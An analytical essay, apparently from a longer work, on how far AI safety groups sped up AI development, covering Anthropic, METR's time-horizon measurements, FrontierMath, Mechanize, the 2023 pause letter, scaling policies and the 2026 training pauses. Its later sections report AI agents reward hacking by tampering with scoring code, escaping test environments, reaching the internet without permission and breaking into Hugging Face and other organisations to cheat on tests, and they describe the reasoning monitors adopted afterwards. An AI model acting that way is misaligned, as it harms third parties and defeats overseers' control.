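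Eight months to two years is a large effect for a team of a few dozen, but it applies to the date when a model of a certain size first appeared. The dates of later capabilities probably shifted by less. People with safety motives were also only partly responsible. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and Microsoft provided the computers.

In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's founders, one participant agreed that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI with no direct safety benefit, but thought an early start was better overall. They argued that if nobody had scaled up language models until later, chips would have been cheaper by then and progress faster once it began. This argument resembles Christiano's defence of RLHF. An opponent pointed out that the boom had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips, so a delay would also have slowed the hardware. The first participant accepted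 that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still expected the earlier start to mean slower progress later. Neither tried to calculate how much of the initial acceleration that later slowdown would cancel.

### The number for Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues, including his sister Daniela, Kaplan, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction and wanted a company that took safety more seriously.

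People who worried about AI also provided most of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led its first round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then a major funder of safety groups. Ordinary investors were also funding language model companies by then, but in smaller amounts. Cohere raised $125 million in early 2022, and Inflection raised $225 million a few months later. Without money from safety-minded investors, Anthropic would probably still have existed but would have trained smaller models for its first two years.

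Anthropic also recruited people who might not have helped any other company. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* asserts that dozens of its staff work on capabilities because they think it's good for a careful company to be at the frontier, and that they would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are mistaken, and gives no evidence for the number. If it is roughly right, the usual argument from replaceability is weaker for Anthropic. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise have joined Google hardly changes the total amount of capabilities work, but hiring someone who would otherwise have done safety research increases it. This applies less to the founders, most of whom were already building large models at OpenAI and might well have stayed.

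In mid-2023 Karnofsky published a "playbook" of ways to reduce the risk from AI, including running a successful and careful AI company. A critic replied in the comments that such a company makes the race worse. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had caused OpenAI to add two significant product features over the previous nine months, and had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months in that time. This estimate rested mostly on the critic's belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. The critic thought OpenAI could have taken its time without Anthropic, because Google had not been a serious competitor during this period.

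Some reporting supports the first step. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic pushed OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT quickly. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and has said it held Claude back partly to avoid starting a race. If the reporting is right, the rumours started one even though Anthropic had not released Claude.

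Karnofsky mostly objected to the second step. He called it a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier makes transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arrive the same number of months earlier. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the companies already working on AI had enough money to go at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes for regulation.

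He described two simple models of investment. In one, public excitement starts a clock, and money and talent then arrive as fast as the calendar allows, so an earlier product brings everything forward. In the other, investors respond to what AI can do, and the date of a particular product hardly matters. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. If m is the number of months by which a product came out early, and w is a weight from 0 for the second model to 1 for the first, then

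timeline shift ≈ w × m.

Karnofsky gave no figure for w. If it were a quarter, three to five months would become three to five weeks.

The critic answered that the full number of months was a minimum, because earlier investment brings in more talent and chips, and better AI then helps build its successors. Karnofsky didn't see how this could produce more than the original head start. Events that attract money and talent will almost inevitably happen before transformative AI, so having them all three months sooner should save at most about three months.

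Karnofsky had a personal interest in the question, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. His objection is still persuasive. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's launch date could not have changed when GPT-4 first existed. The critic's figure of three to five months, or 13 to 22 weeks, also looks high. Habryka, who was worried about the acceleration, put all the effects of ChatGPT's release at 8 to 16 weeks, and Anthropic was at most one reason for the date of that release. But Karnofsky's argument about ChatGPT assumed that GPT-4's release date would have stayed the same, and the critic believed that Anthropic had brought that date forward too.

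Karnofsky conceded that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration and had been much more negative about careful AI companies. He became less negative once ChatGPT was out and one more competitor seemed to add little, but he remained ambivalent. Neither of them tried to estimate Anthropic's effect after mid-2023, when it became one of the strongest companies in the field and had many more ways to pressure its rivals.

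### Whether safety people still speed AI up

Participants in Nikola Jurkovic's LessWrong thread later argued about how much of this history still applies. One repeated Christiano's share-of-effort argument. Another replied that it might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, but that those two companies had produced a huge share of the past decade's progress and safety researchers had been closely involved with both.

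The first participant thought both points could be true because so few people used to take AGI seriously. Yudkowsky was writing about it at length in 2008, so he accounted for a large part of the discussion, and his audience was unusually talented. Safety people did a small part of all AI work but a much larger part of the work by people who believed in AGI, which is how they came to help create the companies. Now that the idea of AGI is widespread, or "in the water supply", the participant expected that persuading one more person would cause much less acceleration.

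Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on AI, that 100 of them are trying to build AGI, and that 30 of those 100 came to it through the safety community. The community then makes up 0.3% of the field but 30% of the effort that turns out to matter. One more convert adds 1% to that effort. Once 5,000 people are trying to build AGI, another convert adds only 0.02%. The share-of-effort argument uses the same arithmetic in both periods, but in the earlier one people tended to mistakenly compare the safety community with the whole field instead of with the people trying to build AGI.

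Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that helping to create AI companies must count as capabilities work, and that estimates of the harm from safety work will be far too low if they leave it out. He also objected that "believing in AGI" combined two very different groups. He said most machine learning researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become socially acceptable, while a smaller number think independently about what advanced AI will look like. In his view, the independent thinkers cause much of the acceleration, because they work out what should come next and often go on to build it. He thought Anthropic's staff took the idea of AI that improves itself more seriously than people at other companies, and that this helped them catch up from far behind. He made a similar charge about METR's measurements.

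Ngo's first objection is right about the past. Anyone who adds up the effects of safety research without counting the companies will miss the largest ones. But the objection doesn't contradict the claim that newcomers now add little, since OpenAI has already been founded. As another participant in the debate argued, a count that treats all the AI companies as a harm of recruiting people to the cause also has to include the benefits, such as a long public record of worrying about AI before there was money in it.

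His second objection, about the present, is harder to test. It would be correct if companies still took years to notice important ideas that safety-minded people had already described. They have caught up on at least one. Ngo's example of an idea still too strange for most researchers was AI that speeds up its own development, and by August 2026 Axios was reporting that leading figures in the industry believed this was beginning. Independent thinkers may be ahead on something else, but an outsider can't easily tell which of their unusual ideas a company will want in five years.

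### Papers, and people with money and conviction

A safety group's paper has to overcome several obstacles before it speeds up AI, and one of them removed most of the effect of H3 and Mamba. Someone who founds a company or leads one of its research teams avoids most of these obstacles. Amodei didn't have to persuade a stranger at OpenAI to scale up language models, because he was in a position to do it himself.

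The people who founded these companies were also harder to replace than those who produce a given technical result. Several groups usually know enough to get such a result, and the second is often only months behind the first. But in 2010 or 2015, very few people with money or talent were willing to spend years on AGI while their colleagues laughed at it, so losing one of them could have delayed a project for a long time. Such people stopped being scarce largely because the companies they founded succeeded.

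The same group can therefore overestimate one kind of influence and underestimate another. MIRI worried about publishing logical induction, which machine learning researchers then ignored. By then, its conference and its co-founder's introductions had helped DeepMind find its first investor, and they almost certainly did more for capabilities than any theorem MIRI has published. Nobody there could have foreseen all of this in 2010, but the example suggests looking first at the people a group introduces, trains and inspires. Ngo has made a related point about research. He now thinks that before treating alignment work as very good and capabilities work as very bad, he and others should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between them.

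One participant in the debate about recruitment suggested judging a programme by whether it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. By that test, a fellowship that sends most of its graduates to frontier companies deserves more scrutiny than most interpretability papers. But each additional graduate joins thousands of existing employees, and an investment of $2.25 million would now pay for less than an hour of Anthropic's operations. To have as large an effect as safety groups had in 2010, a group would have to attract money and talent to an approach to AI that the companies still consider a dead end.

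## METR's and Epoch's measurements of AI progress

A group that only measures AI doesn't build anything a company can sell, but companies may learn from its results what to improve, and the results may persuade investors that AI is advancing quickly. Richard Ngo thinks people working on AI safety still cause a good deal of acceleration, and has said that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, underestimates how much METR contributes to it. The same question arises for Epoch AI, a small research organisation that tracks the computing power, data and money behind AI and writes difficult tests for models.

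### The time-horizon chart

METR's best-known result is a chart, first published in March 2025, of the length of task that AI models can complete. METR gathered about 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. It paid skilled people to do them and recorded how long they took, or estimated the time where it had no human attempt to go on. AI models then tried the same tasks. For each model, METR fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

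P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function that RLHF uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.7, for example, the model succeeds on about 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, though people often take it for the time a model can work unsupervised. The model usually finishes much faster than a human would.

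In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons that long.

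These numbers come from a particular kind of work. Real jobs are often messier and less well defined than METR's tasks, and harder to do without knowing an existing project (METR, 2026). When METR's researchers applied the method to operating a computer by sight, they got horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Who used the chart, and whether it changed spending

Companies, investors, governments and journalists have used or discussed METR's measurements. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 in August 2025 included METR's assessment of the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) used the trend to suggest that in 2027 AI could be doing tasks that take a person weeks. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia extended the trend to predict that agents could reliably do a full day's expert work by 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that METR's stricter measure,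 the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. *MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart of the trend the most misunderstood graph in AI.

None of these uses shows that anyone spent more because of the chart. An investor who quotes it may have decided to invest for other reasons, and Sequoia had invested in OpenAI years earlier. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already announced plans to spend around $320 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, weeks before METR published the chart. They went on to spend more than that, but their sales of AI services were also growing quickly. Crediting the chart with any of the increase would require evidence such as a board paper or an investor's memo that gives it as a reason for a larger sum.

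Even a small effect on spending would matter. If METR's chart had raised AI investment by a lasting 1%, it would have shifted timelines by about three days, using the conversion Christiano used for ChatGPT. But 1% of those four companies' planned 2025 spending was more than $3 billion, which is a lot to attribute to one chart.

### A target for companies

A company could also train its models to do well on METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its tasks, and that only 14 of them fell in the range that mattered most for the best models at the time. A company could generate similar tasks or buy them from a contractor. OpenAI openly trains its programming models in cybersecurity and machine learning engineering, which account for most of the tasks in that range. According to the post, though, OpenAI probably doesn't do this to improve its results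 on METR's chart, since it likely has other incentives to improve these skills.

Barnes discussed the worry in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded in February 2025. She said METR's tests had too few tasks for a company to train on directly, and that a company could only use them to check how well its own training was working. She argued that if this gave multibillion-dollar projects a substantial boost, METR should be able to sell its tests for a great deal of money.

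Barnes's argument assumes that companies know what a good test is worth. Earlier in the interview, she said that people at companies and universities often avoid collecting data from human workers because they find it annoying, even when it would clearly help their research most. If companies neglect such work, a free test could help them even though they would never have paid for it. She recognised that this was the critics' claim but didn't show it was wrong.

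People who know the tests well disagree about this. One researcher who wrote a task for METR's suite is now less proud of it. The researcher thinks that companies try to score higher on the chart and that this drives a noticeable part of short-term progress. Another critic said that long, independent work on AI research was among the last skills they wanted companies to optimise. A member of METR's staff replied that it was hard to draw attention to such a measure during a boom without creating some hype, but still considered the project "highly net positive".

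AI companies were already working on longer tasks when METR's chart came out. In the two months before, OpenAI had released Operator, which uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which can spend half an hour on a report. Anthropic had released Claude Code, a programming agent. Customers wanted products that could do more work on their own, so the companies had a strong reason to build models that could complete longer tasks, whether or not anyone measured their progress.

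### Better ways of using existing models

METR has to find out what a model can do when given good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts, a process researchers call elicitation. If METR publishes a method that improves a model's performance, anyone can use that method.

Barnes gave the example of KernelBench, which tests whether models can rewrite the low-level code behind AI programs to run faster. Published results suggested that models could speed this code up by only 1 to 5%. After one METR researcher worked on the problem for four weeks, models could roughly double the code's speed. Barnes put the cost at about $30 a task, compared with hundreds of dollars for a human engineer. Faster code is almost as good as extra chips, so this work could plausibly have advanced AI capabilities as a side effect.

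A company that copied the method would have saved about four weeks of one researcher's time. Barnes had the impression that the leading companies generally knew as much as METR about getting the most out of their models. She also expected them to go much further with kernels, the code in this example, because they profit from faster ones. She agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that such results might prompt other developers to try automating their research. Learning that the method works could matter more to those developers than saving the four weeks.

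### Earlier warning and better rules

The same measurements can help people who want to make AI safer. Barnes argued that if nobody outside the companies publishes what models can do, the companies will still show investors and potential hires, but politicians and the public won't know. She expects governments to act only once it is obvious that models have dangerous abilities. Many safety researchers also joined the field only after seeing ChatGPT or GPT-4. She would consider the world safer if a measurement brought AI forward by a month but brought a new law forward by a year.

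Barnes also thought that established tests make it easier to pass laws. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to evaluate their models. Opponents could say that such evaluations hardly existed and might be very costly. Barnes thought this objection would have been weaker if somebody had already run such evaluations and could say what they cost. Wiblin thought the bill more likely failed because rich and well-connected companies campaigned against it.

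METR's influence on company procedures is easier to document than its influence on laws. It helped develop the companies' scaling policies, which set conditions for building more capable models, and took part in an inquiry into a serious incident in 2026. The UK institute's calculation shows that a government body uses METR's data, but not that any rule changed because of it. In February 2025 Barnes herself said that nothing METR had yet done amounted to meaningful oversight. It had tested models under confidentiality agreements and had no formal permission to raise the alarm if it found something worrying.

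### Barnes's defence and Ngo's charge

In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, another interview, Barnes said METR's purpose was to help the world better understand AI's capabilities, its risks and where it is heading. She told 80,000 Hours that people at METR had discussed at length whether their work could backfire, and that her own views had changed a good deal. She had come to find it "overly prideful" for a tiny team to assume that it contributed a large part of AI progress. She said that either METR made little difference compared with the companies, or its ten or so researchers were so good that everyone should join them.

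She also thinks small organisations have advantages. METR can work on whatever matters most for safety because it has no product to release and doesn't have to impress politicians. It can change direction quickly, and a company takes less risk by trying a new form of oversight with METR than with a government. She found it plausible that Redwood Research, which she described as two people, was producing about as much alignment research as all the major companies together.

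These views are consistent if small groups achieve the most by doing work that companies neglect. METR's effect on the pace of large AI projects then depends on whether any of that work also helps companies build more capable models.

In a debate about whether people working on AI safety still speed up AI, someone brought up the "right early" reply to Christiano from 2021, which is usually credited to Barnes. Ngo found this interesting because he thought Barnes was now making "a very similar mistake" about METR. His criticism fits his view that companies build what independent thinkers work out first, but he did not estimate METR's effect in days.

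Barnes's interview can't settle this, because she gave it a month before METR published the chart. Her argument from size is also less convincing for a publication than for engineering work, since ten people can write something that everyone in the industry reads. But Ngo is right only if companies learned something from METR that they would otherwise have learned much later. The agents that companies had released by March 2025 suggest that they had chosen this direction without the chart. Ngo's argument may better fit METR's work in early 2023, when Barnes's team was already building agents out of GPT-4 and Claude to see what they could do.

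### Christiano's argument for sharing

The team was then called ARC Evals, and Barnes had started it with Christiano in 2022. At first it published little about those agents. In the summer of 2023 it asked Christiano to explain publicly why he thought it should share more, and he did so in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. His wild guess was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He thought that realistic improvements in people's understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

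Christiano had several reasons to expect little harm. The people keenest to speed up AI already know the models well, so public measurements mostly inform everyone else. Many of the keenest are also working as fast as the supply of chips and trained staff allows. Researchers also tend to discover the same methods on their own. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

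As in his defence of RLHF, he also expected faster progress now to mean slower progress later. Suppose that sharing information brings progress forward by one day, but companies then advance more slowly because they have already made the easiest improvements, and this gives back c days. The final timeline shift is 1 − c days. If a day of preparation shortly before dangerous systems arrive is worth v times as much as a day now, the net benefit, in present days, is

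v × c − 1.

For agents built from language models, Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5 and v about 2, which makes the net benefit zero. He could sympathise with values of c from 0 to 0.9, which, with v at 2, give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents did any harm, though he strongly advised against doing it on purpose. Barnes gave an extreme illustration of the same idea. If people knew that aliens would one day give them an immensely powerful computer, they would want to do some AI research beforehand, to learn about safety before everything happened at once.

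He also repeated his objection to Habryka that the supposed causes of acceleration add up to more than all the variation in AI's pace. Given his concession to Habryka about independent causes, the objection works only against claims that a single cause had an enormous effect.

Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they work in steps people can read, and that they might become as useful as people before any serious "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. One critic, who still favoured sharing information, expected companies to train whole agents by reinforcement learning instead, and they largely did. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 and other recent models were reward hacking in its tests, sometimes by tampering with the code that scored them. This weakens the claim that faster progress in agents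 is harmless, but people know about the problem partly because METR published the kind of information Christiano wanted it to share.

Most safety researchers who gave an opinion seem to have agreed with him about sharing. Before Open Philanthropy offered grants for measuring what language models can do, one of its staff sent a survey to 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive about the plan. The survey shows that the funder wasn't acting against its peers' views, but it can't show how much such measurements speed up AI.

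### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known test. Epoch announced it in November 2024 as a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and on the same day Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that support. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but a reserved 50.

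Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems.

Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could use the problems to compare training methods and keep the ones that worked best. Barnes had argued that if METR's tests were valuable to companies in this way, METR could sell them. OpenAI did pay for Epoch's test, so it evidently thought the test was worth having. Part of the test's value may have been publicity, since a jump from 2% to 25% made a striking announcement.

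There is little sign that access to the FrontierMath problems gave OpenAI a lasting lead. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, though OpenAI had tested a different version the previous December. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, with about 19%, although Google didn't have the access that OpenAI had.

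Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months as a test of the best models. When Epoch released its 50 problems in July 2025, the top score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, or no longer able to distinguish between the best models. The rise in scores doesn't show that FrontierMath helped to cause it, because companies could also measure their progress with mathematics competitions, computer-checked proofs and private tests. It would be better to check whether models improved more on FrontierMath than on equally hard problems that no company had seen.

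### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to make it possible to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks and receive automatic scores. Building them takes much the same skills as writing tests because, as METR notes, any task a computer can grade can also be used to train a model.

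Critics complained that donors who wanted to make AI safer had paid for the research and experience behind a company that would speed up its development. Open Philanthropy had been Epoch's main funder. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told critics in 2025 that he wanted AI to develop fast enough to benefit his parents and friends, and would accept limited extra risk for that. He was speaking for himself, but his answer shows that a group can take money from safety donors without sharing their wish to slow AI down.

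In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that Mechanize was working with Anthropic. It also cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At least one frontier company was evidently pursuing this kind of work by then, which makes it less likely that METR's tasks, fewer than 200 in the original chart, gave the companies something they would otherwise have lacked.

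Mechanize is also much easier to replace than DeepMind or OpenAI was at its founding. Several larger suppliers, including Surge and Mercor, were already selling training data to the same companies. If Besiroglu and his colleagues had stayed at Epoch, Anthropic could have bought most of its environments elsewhere or built them itself. Mechanize's founders have argued that the course of technology is largely fixed and that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. If they are right, their company can bring it forward only slightly.

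## Outside efforts to slow the companies, and the pauses of 2026

If technology's course is as fixed as Mechanize's founders think, nobody can do much to slow AI down either. Safety groups have tried mainly by asking companies to stop, or by persuading them to promise to stop if their models became too dangerous. No company announced a pause when campaigners asked for one in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their most important training, and people who had spent years arguing for pauses could reasonably wonder how much of this was their doing.

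### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a small non-profit that campaigns on threats to human survival, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 31,000 people signed, including, according to The Decoder, Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind.

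| Company | April to September 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said it was not training GPT-5; added images and speech to ChatGPT |
| Google | Merged its two AI labs; released PaLM 2; trained Gemini |
| Anthropic | Released Claude 2; agreed to an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 for anyone to download |
| xAI | Musk announced the company in July; it began training its first models |

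PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were weaker than GPT-4, so the companies could release them without going against the letter. Gemini is the clearest case of a company ignoring the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk signed the letter, which was dated two weeks after he registered xAI.

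OpenAI appeared to comply. In April Altman said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI was still turning GPT-4 into products, and a letter its chief executive thought poorly of is unlikely to have made it drop plans for a successor within three weeks. If it had no such plans, the letter had no effect on OpenAI, even though the company did for a while what the institute wanted. In November Altman told the *Financial Times* that work on GPT-5 had begun.

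That September the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the *Guardian* that the letter had made it socially acceptable to talk about the dangers of AI, although competition had kept the companies from pausing. Other events that year fit his claim. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety.

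But ChatGPT had been out for only four months when the letter appeared, and politicians could try it themselves, so they might have become worried without the letter. They did learn from the letter that many experts were worried too, which they could not have learned from a chatbot. It may therefore have brought the public debate forward by some weeks or months, but nobody has shown that a particular law or decision depended on it.

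No government imposed a moratorium in those six months. The institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter, but companies have continued to train larger models.

### Promises to stop

In September 2023 ARC Evals, which became METR that December, proposed a less demanding approach in which each company would adopt a "responsible scaling policy". The company would list the abilities it considered dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections each one required. It would test its models regularly. If a model gained one of these abilities before the protections were ready, the company would stop until they were.

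Supporters saw this as a compromise between people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who thought dangerous AI was decades away could accept a pause that would begin only if tests showed otherwise, and a company could accept it because it placed no burden on the company at first. Some supporters would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause but didn't expect to get one. They also saw a risk that governments would treat the companies' promises as a substitute for laws.

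The idea spread quickly, and ARC Evals influenced the industry's written procedures despite its small size. Anthropic published the first such policy a week before ARC Evals published its own proposal. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a policy in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write similar policies, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks acceptable.

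The later policies were mostly weaker. Many companies described their tests and protections only vaguely, and some said nothing about withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

Before 2026, the policies had a more visible effect on how companies released models than on when they released them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied stricter protections and released the model the same day. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent that July. Preparing the protections took staff and computing power that could have gone into making the models more capable, but neither company reported a delay.

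In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, rolling back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The new policy relied instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

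A promise to pause affects the pace only if the company would otherwise have continued and keeps the promise. A company loses more by pausing when its competitors are close behind, so it is most tempted to drop the promise just when the promise would start to matter. Anthropic was more sympathetic to the idea than any other frontier company, but it kept the unconditional version for less than two and a half years. In early 2026, someone who had helped present the original proposal concluded that voluntary promises by single companies were unlikely to hold.

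### The attack on Hugging Face and the summer pauses

Five months after Anthropic weakened its promise, OpenAI began the first of several pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents escape from a test environment and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces the attack to its own models and says so publicly |
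| 28 July | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies call for an international effort to pace AI |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood researchers begin work at OpenAI's offices |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its unreleased model Astra may be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on the attack, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
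| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some of its riskier training |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to embed outside evaluators |
| 20 September | A research model gets onto the internet; OpenAI pauses again |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model |

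While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for a way to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious the earlier activity was. They made repairs, and OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI stopped them only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

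In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack and because of preliminary evidence that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might be able to find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI didn't credit any outside group with the decision. This is only weak evidence that outside groups had no influence, since companies seldom credit those who press them to slow down.

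OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave no start date for this hold. If the hold began on 20 July, when the company connected the attack to its own models, it lasted 39 days. Smaller training runs continued under stricter rules, so OpenAI's research as a whole was delayed less.

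The conditions for restarting may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now has automated systems read its strongest models' reasoning and actions whenever they use tools in training or testing. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On a fixed budget, a company can therefore do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work. If computing power for this work were the only limit on OpenAI's progress, the company would lose the equivalent of 61 days every year. The true loss is certainly smaller, because much of its research needs no such monitoring and OpenAI can buy more chips. Still, a safety group that wanted to measure its effect on OpenAI's pace would learn more from these lasting requirements than from the two-week pause.

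METR and Redwood arrived after the pause had probably begun. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits, the first starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. Their work did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

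The researchers could still have had some influence. OpenAI received private versions of the report before the second and third visits, and its own report drew partly on their findings. But OpenAI had announced its new safeguards eight days before either report came out. The researchers also admitted they worried that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their choices about wording and redactions. Any group that depends on a company's goodwill for access can't easily demand that the company slow down.

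The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), the signers, who included Dario Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders, wanted the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Critics called the letter naive about China and a bid to shape regulation in the companies' favour. They also asked why people who could stop the work themselves wanted Washington to do it.

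There were about as many signers as people working full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025. But the signers build the models, and a company can't carry on without them. An unnamed source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling safely, and that researchers inside them were seriously concerned (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Worried employees are therefore a more plausible direct cause of the August measures than any outside group.

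OpenAI also had to consider the government. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, but that the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them. A company that expected either kind of review had good reason to show that it could control its own models.

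Anthropic made a smaller pause in the same weeks. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Here too, the known trigger was a problem with the company's own models. Halting the outside tests also briefly reduced the work available to independent evaluators.

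### The September pause and Anthropic's delay

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. The response was faster and broader than in July, and OpenAI again reported no involvement by any outside group.

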